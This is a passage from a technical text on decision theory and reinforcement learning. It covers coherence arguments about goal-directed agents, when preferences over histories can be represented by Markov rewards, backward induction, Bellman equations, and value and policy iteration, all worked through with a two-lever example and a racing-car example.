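U_π(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π produces only histories with utility 1, so its expected utility is 1. No history has a higher utility, so π is optimal whatever the environment law. A constant utility would also make π optimal, but it would make every other policy optimal too. Under U_π, another policy's expected utility is the probability that it never departs from π, so any policy that departs from π with positive probability does strictly worse.

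For example, if U is 1 for the four histories with two safe pulls and 0 for the other twelve, "always pull the safe lever" is the best policy, even if the risky lever always pays.

A history utility cannot produce a strict preference for randomising. The expected utility of a randomising policy is a weighted average of the expected utilities of deterministic policies, so it can't exceed the best of them.

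*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) uses nearly the same construction, but with one unit of utility for each step at which the agent follows π. This works equally well when the horizon is fixed. If the agent can prolong the interaction, it might depart from π once to gain more steps on which it follows π, so only the all-or-nothing version is sure to make π optimal.

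Shah was answering the argument that a very capable AI agent will not make choices that leave it needlessly worse off, so it will look like an expected utility maximiser and will therefore pursue goals. Shah's counterexamples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise some expected utility without having a goal in the ordinary sense.

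The post started a long debate. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted the argument as technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between the axioms and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has. By that standard, a robot that wants to fetch coffee but twitches instead is incoherent, even though twitching would be optimal under some other utility. The post *there are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputed an earlier step, arguing that the theorems usually cited don't show that an agent who violates the axioms will follow a dominated strategy, which is one that some alternative sometimes beats and never does worse than. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows only that such an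 agent cannot be represented as maximising expected utility.

Shah's mathematical point is correct, and Grace's reply is compatible with it. Shah expects an agent that maximises an explicitly written utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple. Whether the agents people build will care about outcomes is still disputed, and the theorems don't settle it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives two reasons to expect objectives of some kind, both concerning how agents come into existence: competition may eliminate agents that others can exploit, and reinforcement learning scores an agent's actions with an explicit reward.

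### What restores content to the theory

The construction of U_π starts with a policy and derives a utility from it. A designer usually fixes U first, and the theory then severely limits which policies are optimal. For example, if U is the number of payoffs and θ = 0.8, every optimal policy pulls the risky lever both times.

Limiting the features that U may depend on can also rule out policies, even if its values remain open. Suppose U can be any function of the number of payoffs. Then pulling the risky lever first and the safe lever second, whatever happens on the first pull, can be the best policy only if U is constant. The safe lever pays less often, so it is the right second pull after both a payoff and a miss only if an extra payoff never raises utility. But if an extra payoff never raises utility and sometimes lowers it, the safe lever is also the better first pull.

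The post *a simple toy coherence theorem* similarly restricts rewards to the final state. Without that restriction, any policy is again optimal for some choice of rewards, because a large enough reward for the action it prescribes outweighs everything that comes later.

A third option is to hold U constant while the environment changes. Suppose an agent gets a single pull and knows θ. It pulls the risky lever when θ is 0.2 and when θ is 0.8, but the safe lever when θ is 0.5. The expected utility of the risky lever is

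θ × U(R1) + (1 − θ) × U(R0),

which is a straight line in θ, while the expected utility of the safe lever doesn't change. If the line is above that level at 0.2 and at 0.8, it is also above it at 0.5. No utility over histories explains these choices, unless the agent is indifferent between the levers in all three cases.

This test assumes that we know what the agent believes. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of model and goal. For example, an agent trying to maximise payoffs would make exactly these choices if it believed θ was above 0.55 when it was really 0.2, but had correct beliefs in the other two cases.

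### Rewards that depend on the whole history

Any history utility can become a sum of rewards if each reward may depend on everything that came before. Call the latest action together with the observation that followed it a transition, such as R1. Give a utility to unfinished histories as well, and let the reward for transition t after history h be the change in utility:

r(t; h) = U(h followed by t) − U(h).

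When we add up these rewards, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one. The empty history's utility is the same for every policy, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking of policies. The values of unfinished histories don't affect the ranking either. Setting them all to zero moves the whole reward to the last step.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that this makes the reward hypothesis trivially true for anyone who accepts the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But a reward that can depend on the whole history is of little practical use. The reward for a payoff on the tenth pull could differ across all 262,144 histories of the first nine pulls, so the designer must specify as many numbers as before. An agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute the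 reward. Designers want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition.

### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues identify exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They consider preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories of any finite length, including the empty history ε. For a lottery A and a transition t, let t·A be the lottery in which t happens first and a history drawn from A follows. Let γ be a discount function, which gives each transition a number from 0 to 1. Their new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that for all lotteries A and B and every transition t,

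1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A,

where ∼ means "exactly as good as". If γ(t) = 1, both sides are coin tosses between A and B. The only difference is which of the two t precedes, and the axiom says that the designer doesn't care.

The axiom is easier to read in terms of utility. Take the average utility u of each side, multiply by 1 + γ(t) and rearrange:

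u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Putting a transition t in front of two prospects multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t). A transition can therefore make the future matter less, or not at all, but it cannot reverse the ranking of the prospects.

The theorem says that preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there is a reward r(t) for each transition such that the utility with u(ε) = 0 and

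u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

represents them. The reward is unique up to its scale. Applying the formula repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives

r(t₁) + γ(t₁) r(t₂) + γ(t₁) γ(t₂) r(t₃).

The proof starts with the utility u given by the first four axioms, shifted so that u(ε) = 0, where ε is the empty history. Let r(t) be the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Setting A to any history h and B to ε turns the difference formula into u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t) × u(h), which is the required equation. Conversely, suppose the equation holds for histories. Averaging extends it to lotteries, so u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A), and likewise for B. Subtracting these two equations removes r(t) and leaves the difference formula, which is equivalent to the axiom. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean 4.

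Because the discount can depend on the transition, a Markov reward can represent more goals than one might expect. These all work for two pulls:

| Utility | Reward | Discount after a payoff | Discount after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payoffs | 1 for a payoff | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0.8 and 1 for zero, one and two payoffs | 0.8 for a payoff | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 for at least one payoff, otherwise 0 | 1 for a payoff | 0 | 1 |
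| 0 if both pulls pay, otherwise −1 | −1 for a miss | 1 | 0 |

The second row describes the designer from the previous section who considered one certain payoff as good as an 80% chance of two. A first payoff adds 0.8, and a second adds only 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. In the last two rows, a discount of 0 means the outcome is already decided and nothing later counts.

With a single fixed discount, only the first row would be possible, because a second payoff would have to be worth the same after a payoff as after a miss. According to Bowling and colleagues, Silviu Pitis showed more generally in 2019 that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference we might consider rational, and gave three further axioms that justify a discount that depends on the state and action.

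Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm for recovering r and γ from a designer's preferences. It takes the utility of each transition alone, u(t), and of the same transition twice in a row, u(t·t). The reward is u(t), and the discount is u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. For a payoff in the second row, the discount is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. The formula is undefined for a miss, because both utilities are zero, so the designer has to compare other histories. A miss followed by a payoff is worth 0.8, the same as a payoff alone, so the discount after a miss is 1.

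### A goal that no Markov reward represents

Suppose now that the designer wants exactly one payoff in two pulls, so U is 1 for one payoff and 0 for none or two. A payoff on the second pull is good after a miss and bad after a payoff:

u(R0 S1) − u(R0 S0) = 1 − 0 = 1

u(R1 S1) − u(R1 S0) = 0 − 1 = −1

By temporal γ-indifference, these two differences must equal γ(R0)(u(S1) − u(S0)) and γ(R1)(u(S1) − u(S0)), respectively. If a history with one payoff so far has utility 1 and a history with none has utility 0, then u(S1) − u(S0) = 1. The discount γ(R1) would then have to be −1, which is outside the allowed range.

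The designer can't avoid this by giving single pulls other utilities. If u(S1) − u(S0) is positive, the discount after R1 has to be negative. If it is negative, the discount after R0 has to be negative, and if it is zero, neither equation has a solution. Letting the reward differ between the first and second pull doesn't help either, since the second pull's reward would still have to be higher for a payoff after one first result and higher for a miss after the other.

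The failure affects behaviour as well as scores. After a first payoff, the agent should pull the lever less likely to pay, and after a first miss, it should pull the one more likely to pay. No Markov reward with discounts from 0 to 1 can make both choices strictly best.

The designer can solve this problem by having each transition also record whether there has already been a payoff. The reward can then be 1 for a first payoff and −1 for a second, with no discounting. For more than two pulls, the record must distinguish between no payoffs, one payoff and more than one, with a reward of 0 for a third payoff and any after it. Bowling and colleagues describe such additions as a finite state machine that runs alongside the environment. Recording the entire history would make every history utility Markov, but it would also bring back the enormous table. Whether a reward is practical therefore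 depends on how much of the past must be recorded.

### Reward multipliers

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, add a simpler condition to the four axioms. Memorylessness requires that if two lotteries start from the same state, the preference between them doesn't depend on how the agent reached that state. Before and after a transition t, the designer therefore ranks the possible continuations in the same way. Two utilities that rank all lotteries alike differ only in scale and zero point, so

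u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t) × u(h), with m(t) > 0.

The factor m(t) is called a reward multiplier. Unlike γ(t), it can exceed 1, for example when an investment doubles the value of everything the agent produces later. A stronger axiom, additivity, makes every multiplier equal to 1, so the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards.

The goal of exactly one payoff also violates memorylessness, because it needs a discount of −1, which isn't positive. Bowling and colleagues state that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness once γ can be any non-negative number, but this is true only if γ is always positive. For example, the goal of at least one payoff has a discount of 0 after a payoff, so the designer becomes indifferent between continuations that they ranked before. Memorylessness forbids this unless the payoff also changes the state.

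### Rankings of policies

A designer could also specify which policies are acceptable instead of ranking histories. David Abel and colleagues studied this approach in 2021 for environments with finitely many states and deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. They found cases where no Markov reward gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate the result as though every finite environment had such a case. This is too strong, because in an environment with only one state, the designer can just reward the acceptable actions.

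Bowling and colleagues examine two of these counterexamples. The first has two states, and the only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the left state and action 1 in the right state. But an agent that takes action 2 in the left state never reaches the right state, so changing its action in the right state produces the same histories. The two policies therefore have the same value under any utility over histories, including any Markov reward, and a designer who prefers one of them must care about something other than the histories.

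The second counterexample is more troubling, because the goal is easy to understand. The agent should take different actions in the two states, and it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. Suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Each policy's value is then the sum of one amount for its action in the left state and another for its action in the right state. Write V₁₂ for the value of taking action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, and so on. Then

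V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂,

since both sides add up the same four amounts. The two acceptable policies on the left therefore can't both be better than the two unacceptable ones on the right. The goal of exactly one payoff has the same structure, and the solution is also the same. In later work, Abel and colleagues resolved the counterexample by adding information to the state.

### Goals that violate the earlier axioms

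More memory can't help if the designer's preferences have no utility representation. Bowling and colleagues show that this can happen when the designer maximises one reward subject to a limit on the average of another. Suppose the designer wants as many payoffs as possible, with θ = 0.8, but will accept at most one risky pull on average. Two safe pulls yield 1.1 payoffs and respect the limit, while two risky pulls yield 1.6 but exceed it, so the designer prefers the safe pair. If each option is mixed half and half with two safe pulls, the first still yields 1.1 payoffs, but the second now averages one risky pull and 1.35 payoffs. The designer therefore prefers the second mixture, a reversal that violates independence.

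Penalising variance causes a similar problem. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If the penalty on the variance of the total is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the number received. They attribute this to a violation of temporal γ-indifference that a larger state would fix. With a larger state, a reward could produce this policy, but it couldn't reproduce the designer's whole ranking, because the penalty also violates independence. Suppose the penalty is four times the variance. A certain 1 is better than a certain 0, so independence requires an even chance of 1 or 0 to be better than a certain 0 too, but it scores only 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, which is worse.

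A designer might also refuse to trade any safety for payoffs, which violates continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show how to represent such preferences with several rewards in strict order of priority, where a lower one matters only if the higher ones are tied. They characterise these rewards for Markov decision processes with memoryless preferences. They also find that the optimal policies keep many of the convenient properties of optimal policies for a single reward, unlike optimal policies under constraints on averages.

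Other recent work still allows dependence on the past. Abel and Ho describe a 2025 method by Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues that includes a running total in the state, so an agent can aim for a total within a given range. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats whole histories as the states of the decision problem and evaluates them recursively.

Abel and Ho also stress that Bowling and colleagues' theorem depends on how one turns preferences over histories into preferences over policies. For interactions without a fixed end, Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the histories it has produced so far are always at least as good. Abel and Ho find this natural but only one of several options. With a fixed horizon, the designer can compare complete histories, so the question doesn't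 arise.

When one Markov reward leads to the right behaviour, others may too. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues on adding extra rewards to guide an agent. The extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged if they take the form of a difference in potential, where potential is a number assigned to each state. The agent then loses any gain from moving to a higher potential when it moves back down. In Abel and Ho's example, a runner training for a marathon rewards every improvement on the previous day's time. Without an equal penalty for getting slower, the best plan is to improve, slip back and improve again, indefinitely.

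Abel and Ho observe that Markov rewards are popular much more because they are easy to compute with than because of the goals they can express. A reward that depends only on the latest transition suits dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem by combining the solutions of shorter ones.

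## How is the best policy found when the model is exact?

Dynamic programming does not require rewards. If the interaction ends after a fixed number of steps, the method works for any utility over complete histories and is called backward induction. The designer first decides what the agent should do on its last turn, after every history that could lead there, and then works back to the first turn.

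### Backward induction

The problem forms a tree. The root is the empty history, with one branch for each first action. Each of these splits into one branch for each observation, and so on until every branch ends in a complete history. The designer labels each complete history with its utility and moves back towards the root. Where the environment is about to respond, the label is the average of the labels one step further on, weighted by their probabilities. Where the agent is about to act, it is the largest of those labels. Writing F for the labels at the points where the agent acts or the interaction ends,

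F(h) = U(h) for every complete history h

F(hₜ) = max over actions a of [ sum over observations o of Q(o ∣ hₜ, a) × F(hₜao) ]

where hₜao is the history hₜ followed by action a and observation o. The policy takes an action that attains the maximum. Ortega calls F the future utility and uses the older name Expectimax for the procedure, which alternates between expectations and maxima.

To prove that no policy does better, let F_π(hₜ) be the expected utility of following policy π from hₜ onwards. It equals U(h) for complete histories, and otherwise

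F_π(hₜ) = sum over actions a of π(a ∣ hₜ) × [ sum over observations o of Q(o ∣ hₜ, a) × F_π(hₜao) ].

If we substitute this equation into itself until only complete histories remain, we multiply together exactly the factors of π(h) and Q(h). The value of F_π at the empty history is therefore the expected utility EU(π).

We can show by induction that F_π(hₜ) is at most F(hₜ) for every policy and every history. For complete histories the two are equal. If the claim holds for all histories one step longer than hₜ, then replacing F_π by F inside the brackets can't lower the sum, because no probability is negative. The result is an average over actions, which can't exceed its largest term, F(hₜ). The claim therefore holds for hₜ too, and so for every history back to the empty one. If the policy always takes a maximising action, both inequalities become equalities, so the policy is optimal from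 the start and after every history, including histories it would never produce itself.

In *On the Correctness of Monadic Backward Induction*, Brede and Botta (2020) give a computer-checked proof of this kind, written in the programming language Idris. The proof covers a wider class of problems, in which the designer may combine uncertain outcomes in ways other than averaging. An earlier proof in the same framework had shown that backward induction maximises the score computed step by step. Brede and Botta add the substitution step above, which links that score to the value of whole trajectories. They also show that this link can fail when the designer doesn't use ordinary expectations.

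The resulting policy is deterministic, apart from ties, which the designer can break in any way. Ortega suggests taking the first action in alphabetical order. Randomising can't beat the best deterministic policy, as the previous section showed. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derive this from the fact that expected utility is linear in the policy's probabilities. This assumes that the agent remembers its history. An agent that can't tell two histories apart has to act the same way after both, and may gain by randomising.

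The argument also requires a law that doesn't depend on the policy. Ortega and Lee note that the argument doesn't apply to game theory, where the other player has their own utility. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who has read the agent's program beats any deterministic policy. The law Q can describe an opponent who reacts to the agent's past moves, but not one who reacts to the probabilities behind the agent's next move.

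### The best policy for exactly one payoff

In the two-lever problem with θ = 0.8, suppose again that utility is 1 for exactly one payoff and 0 otherwise. No Markov reward could represent this goal without a record of past payoffs, but backward induction on histories handles it easily. After a payoff the agent needs a miss, and after a miss it needs a payoff, so the chances of success on the second pull are:

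| First result | Pull the safe lever | Pull the risky lever | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Miss | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

These numbers are the same whichever lever the agent pulled first. For the first pull, the designer averages the last column:

Safe lever first: 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.6075

Risky lever first: 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.52

The best policy therefore starts with the safe lever, stays with it after a payoff and switches to the risky lever after a miss. It succeeds with probability 0.6075. The agent should start with the safe lever because it misses more often, and a first miss is better for the agent than a first payoff. After a first miss, the risky lever is likely to supply the payoff the agent needs, but after a first payoff the agent needs a miss, and neither lever is likely to miss.

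If the agent had to fix both pulls in advance, it would do best to pull the safe lever twice, which gives exactly one payoff with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495. One pull of each lever gives 0.47 in either order, and two risky pulls give 0.32. Reacting to the first result therefore raises the chance of success by 0.6075 − 0.495 = 0.1125. All of this gain comes from histories that begin with a miss, which have probability 0.45 and in which switching levers raises the chance of success by 0.25.

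The first result is useful because the agent can tell from it which history it is in, and so what it still needs. The agent learns nothing about the levers, since it already knows their probabilities. When utility equalled the number of payoffs, the same kind of switching lowered expected utility by 0.05, because a miss didn't change the value of a further payoff. Observations can thus be useful in a fully known environment, but only if the environment is random. When the law is deterministic, a deterministic policy leads to a single history, so a fixed list of actions does just as well. Brede and Botta give the example of a machine that has to perform four operations, with set-up costs that depend on the order. The solution is the cheapest permitted order.

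### Rewards as changes in the best attainable value

The previous section turned a history utility into rewards by giving unfinished histories utilities as well, which could be any numbers. Ortega uses the best attainable value F for this purpose, so that the reward for a step is

r(ao; hₜ) = F(hₜao) − F(hₜ).

In the example, F is 0.6075 at the start, 0.45 after a payoff and 0.8 after a miss. A first payoff therefore has a reward of −0.1575, and a first miss has a reward of 0.1925. For the safe lever, these average to

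0.55 × (−0.1575) + 0.45 × 0.1925 = 0.

For the risky lever the average is 0.8 × (−0.1575) + 0.2 × 0.1925 = −0.0875. In general, F(hₜ) is by definition the average of F(hₜao) under the best action, so the best action has an average reward of zero. Any other action has an average reward of zero or less, and the shortfall is the expected utility that the agent loses by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards.

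The rewards along a complete history add up to U(h) − F(h₁), so the expected utility of any policy is the best attainable value minus the policy's expected total shortfall. For example, the policy that pulls the risky lever twice loses 0.0875 on the first pull. On the second pull, it loses another 0.25 if the first paid off, which has probability 0.8, and nothing if the first missed. Its expected utility is 0.6075 − 0.0875 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.32, as before.

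An agent with these rewards needs no foresight, because taking the action with the highest average reward on the next step is optimal. But the designer can't write them down without first computing F, which already gives the best policy. As Ortega says, decision problems with rewards are most natural when the designer specifies the rewards directly. Backward induction then works with the value V(hₜ), the highest expected sum of rewards still to come:

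V(h) = 0 for every complete history h

V(hₜ) = max over actions a of [ sum over observations o of Q(o ∣ hₜ, a) × (r(ao; hₜ) + V(hₜao)) ]

### Markov decision processes and endless horizons

So far there has been a separate value for every history. In a Markov decision process with a Markov reward, many of these values are equal. If two histories end in the same state with the same number of steps left, the same continuations are available, with the same probabilities and rewards. The designer therefore needs only one value for each state and number of remaining steps.

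Let r(s, a) be the average reward for taking action a in state s, and let γ now be a single discount between 0 and 1. The best expected discounted sum of rewards with n steps left is V₀(s) = 0 for n = 0, and then

Vₙ₊₁(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × (sum over next states s′ of Q(s′ ∣ s, a) × Vₙ(s′)) ].

Many tasks have no natural last step. The utility is then the discounted sum of an endless series of rewards, and there is nowhere for backward induction to start. But after each step the agent again has an endless future ahead of it, so the best value of a state no longer depends on the time. These values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, named after Richard Bellman:

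V*(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × (sum over next states s′ of Q(s′ ∣ s, a) × V*(s′)) ].

V* appears on both sides, so the equation gives a condition that V* must satisfy but doesn't directly give its value. In general, such an equation could have many solutions or none. For example, if γ = 1 and a state s always leads back to itself with no reward, the equation becomes V*(s) = V*(s), which every number satisfies.

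Discounting rules this out. Suppose the designer inserts two guesses, V and W, into the right-hand side, and let d be the largest difference between them in any state. For each action, the two results differ by γ times an average of differences between V and W, so by at most γd. If no action's score changes by more than γd, neither does the best score. Applying the formula therefore reduces the largest difference between any two guesses to at most γ times what it was, which makes the formula a contraction. If V and W were both solutions, applying the formula would leave them unchanged, so d would be at most γd. This is possible only if d = 0, so there is at most one solution. A solution exists because, when the formula is applied repeatedly to any first guess, each change is at most γ times the one before, and the values converge.

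The solution V* is the best attainable value. With finitely many states and actions, no reward exceeds some size M. Backward induction shows that no policy, even one that uses its whole history, can collect more than Vₙ(s) on average in the first n steps. Later rewards add at most γⁿM/(1 − γ), which goes to zero as n grows, so no policy can beat V*(s). A policy that always takes a maximising action in the Bellman equation achieves this value. The lecture notes *Reinforcement Learning* prove this by observing that the policy's own value satisfies the same equation with the policy's actions in place of the maximum. The only solution to that equation is V*.

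The course notes *MDP Basics* call the combined result the fundamental theorem of Markov decision processes. It implies that some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Jamieson uses a value for each pair of state and action, and states that these values are optimal if and only if they satisfy the equation. The designer can therefore check a proposed solution without knowing how it was found.

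### Value iteration and policy iteration

Lecture slides on edX describe a racing car that is cool, warm or overheated and can drive slow or fast. Driving slow earns a reward of 1. A cool car that drives slow stays cool, and a warm one becomes cool or stays warm with equal probability. A cool car that drives fast earns 2 and stays cool or becomes warm with equal probability. A warm car that drives fast overheats, which gives a reward of −10 and ends the run. Let γ be 0.9.

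Value iteration starts with any guess, such as zero for every state, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. On the first sweep, a cool car's best option is to drive fast for 2, and a warm car's is to drive slow for 1. On the second sweep, driving fast in the cool state scores 2 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 3.35, while driving slow scores 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Continuing in this way gives:

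| Sweeps | Cool | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.35 | 2.35 |
| 3 | 4.565 | 3.565 |
| 10 | 10.27 | 9.27 |
| 50 | 15.42 | 14.42 |
| Exact solution | 15.5 | 14.5 |

When the first guess is zero, value iteration is backward induction for longer and longer horizons. After n sweeps, the error is at most γⁿ times the error of the first guess. In this example, that limit is 0.08 after 50 sweeps. The designer usually takes the greedy policy, which picks the best action as if the current values were exact. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, give the standard bound on what this policy can lose, 2γⁿ/(1 − γ) times the error of the first guess. Here the bound is about 1.6 after 50 sweeps, but the actual loss is zero because the greedy policy is already optimal after the first sweep: drive fast when cool and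 slow when warm.

Policy iteration works with policies instead of guesses about values. It has two steps:

1. Evaluate the current policy exactly, by solving one linear equation for each state.
2. In every state, switch to the action that looks best given those values. If no switch helps, stop.

Suppose the designer starts with a car that always drives fast. A warm car is then worth −10. The value of a cool car satisfies V = 2 + 0.9 × (0.5V − 0.5 × 10), so V is about −4.55. Given these values, driving slow is better in both states. The complete run is:

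| Policy when cool, when warm | Value when cool | Value when warm |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, fast | −4.55 | −10 |
| Slow, slow | 10 | 10 |
| Fast, slow | 15.5 | 14.5 |

The first switch makes a cool car drive slow, which isn't optimal but looked right because the first policy would have wrecked the car as soon as it was warm. Once the policy no longer wrecks a warm car, driving fast when cool scores 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, against 10 for driving slow, so the next round switches back. In the last row, driving slow when cool would score only 14.95, which is less than driving fast, so the procedure stops.

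A switch of this kind never makes a policy worse. Following the new policy for one step and then returning to the old one is at least as good as following the old one throughout. The same holds for following the new policy for two steps, three steps and so on, and in the limit forever. If no switch helps, the current values satisfy the Bellman equation and the policy is optimal. Every round before the last strictly improves the policy, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, so policy iteration reaches an optimal policy after finitely many rounds.

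### Three conditions for a recursion

All of these methods replace one large optimisation with many small ones. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, give three jointly sufficient conditions for doing this. The conditions concern the dynamics, the return (the score of a complete history) and the way the designer combines the scores of uncertain histories into one number.

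The condition on the dynamics is that some summary of the history is enough to predict what comes next and can be updated from its previous value and the latest step. In a Markov decision process, the current state is such a summary. If the law changes over time, the summary must include a clock, and if the agent can't observe the state, the summary can be the probabilities of the possible states. In Murjani and Patel's corridor with memory, the summary has to include the first observation, because running reveals it again. The whole history always qualifies as a summary, so for ordinary probabilities the condition can always be met. In practice, what matters is how much shorter than the history the summary can be.

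The return must be built up from one contribution per step, for example by addition. Each contribution may depend on the latest step and on a summary of the earlier steps, which the agent must again be able to update. With discounted rewards, this summary must include the current discount factor γᵗ. Dividing the resulting recursion by γᵗ gives the usual Bellman equation.

The condition on uncertainty has two parts:

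- Combining outcomes in two stages, first within each possible next step and then across those steps, gives the same result as combining them all at once.
- If a known contribution is joined to an uncertain future, the overall score depends only on that contribution and the score of the future.

Expected values always have the first property. They have the second when contributions add up, but may not when contributions combine differently. Suppose the return is the largest single reward, and the agent has already received a reward of 1. One continuation is certain to bring 1, and another brings 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both continuations average 1, so their averages are not enough to choose between them, but the largest reward overall averages 1 with the certain one and 1.5 with the uncertain one.

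Other ways of handling uncertainty can fail the first part. For example, a designer might score a lottery by the average of its worst half. Suppose a fair coin leads to either 0 or 10, or to either 2 or 4, with all four results equally likely. The worst half of the four results is 0 and 2, so the lottery scores 1. But if the designer scores each branch first, the branches score 0 and 2, and the worst half of those is 0. Even a plain average can fail if the designer lists possible outcomes without probabilities. Brede and Botta point out that 1, 2 and 3 average 2, but if 1 lies on one branch and 2 and 3 on another, averaging branch by branch gives 1.75. Their own conditions, published six years earlier, include close counterparts of both parts.

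Some cautious or adventurous attitudes to risk do allow a recursion. Rosas and colleagues give the example of scoring a lottery by

(1/β) × log(average of exp(β × return)),

which penalises spread when β is negative and rewards it when β is positive. A worst-case designer can use backward induction too, as Brede and Botta show.

Rosas and colleagues also require monotonicity to get from a recursion for a given policy to one for the best policy. Monotonicity means that improving the score of what comes later never lowers the total. The induction proof used this property when it replaced F_π by F.

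Their theorems show only that the conditions are sufficient. Ávila Pires and colleagues have a partial converse. They study rankings of distributions of total reward and require that if one continuation is at least as good as another in every state, it remains so when the state is random. They prove that if a ranking violates this requirement, greedy choices are suboptimal in some Markov decision process, even when the designer starts from optimal values. Expected utility always satisfies the requirement, which closely resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

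### Restoring the recursion with a payoff count

When the goal is to get exactly one payoff, one of the conditions fails, but it can be repaired. The levers have no state of their own, so an empty summary of past pulls is enough to predict the next payoff. Expected values handle the uncertainty. But no Markov reward represents the goal, so the return can't be written as a sum of contributions that each depend only on the latest pull.

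Changing how the uncertainty is handled doesn't help. Suppose the return is the number of payoffs, and the designer scores a lottery by its probability of giving exactly one payoff. A future certain to have no payoffs and a future certain to have two both score 0. If one payoff comes before each, the first scores 1 and the second still scores 0. So the score of the future is no longer enough to determine the score of the whole.

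Adding the previous section's payoff count to the state, with its rewards of 1 for a first payoff and −1 for a second, restores the recursion. With one pull left, the values are

V₁(none) = max(0.55, 0.8) = 0.8

V₁(one) = max(−0.55, −0.8) = −0.55

and with two pulls left,

V₂(none) = max(0.55 × (1 − 0.55) + 0.45 × 0.8, 0.8 × (1 − 0.55) + 0.2 × 0.8) = max(0.6075, 0.52) = 0.6075.

The result and the policy are the same as before. Only the value after a payoff changes, from 0.45 to −0.55, because the agent has already collected that payoff of 1.

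With more pulls, tracking the count of payoffs saves a lot of computation. For ten pulls, the recursion needs only three values for each number of pulls left (for no payoffs so far, one, and more than one), instead of a value for every history. The best policy pulls the safe lever nine times, whatever happens, then chooses the risky lever on the last pull if nothing has paid yet and the safe one otherwise. It succeeds with probability of about 0.0044, because even the safe lever pays too often for exactly one payoff in ten pulls to be likely.

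Ávila Pires and colleagues generalise the payoff count to a running total of past rewards, which they call the stock. With a fixed horizon and no discounting, dynamic programming can maximise the expected value of any function of the total reward if the state includes the stock. Their procedure keeps the whole distribution of future rewards for each state instead of only its average. With a suitable starting value of the stock, the worst-half designer's problem also becomes one of maximising expected utility.

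The stock doesn't remove every difficulty with endless horizons. In another of their examples, the agent can wait and earn nothing, or stop and collect a reward of 1. Future rewards are discounted, and the utility is 1 if the discounted total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Stopping after any number of waits gives a utility of 1, so waiting once more never reduces the utility the agent can still get. Even with the optimal values, an agent that chooses greedily may therefore wait forever and end up with a utility of 0. This can't happen with an ordinary discounted sum, because each wait lowers the value of stopping by a factor of γ.

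## Will the agent keep to the policy it chose at the start?

Backward induction gives the designer a complete policy before the agent's first action. The agent could store this policy and look up each action in turn, or it could work out a new plan after every observation. If a new plan could do better than the rest of the original policy, the agent would have a reason to abandon that policy. A policy is dynamically consistent, or time consistent, if the agent never has such a reason.

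### When a new plan cannot improve on the old one

Suppose the agent has a fixed utility function on complete histories, remembers everything that has happened, and updates its probabilities by conditioning. Conditioning on hₜ means ruling out every complete history that does not begin with hₜ and dividing the probabilities of the others by Pr(hₜ), so that they add up to 1 again. Under these assumptions, if a policy π is optimal at the start, the rest of π remains optimal after every history that π produces with positive probability.

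To prove this, suppose that some other way of continuing, σ, had a higher expected utility after such a history hₜ. Let π′ be the policy that switches to σ after hₜ and otherwise follows π. Both policies reach hₜ with the same probability, and they agree on every complete history that does not begin with hₜ. Hence

EU(π′) − EU(π) = Pr(hₜ) × (E_σ[U ∣ hₜ] − E_π[U ∣ hₜ]),

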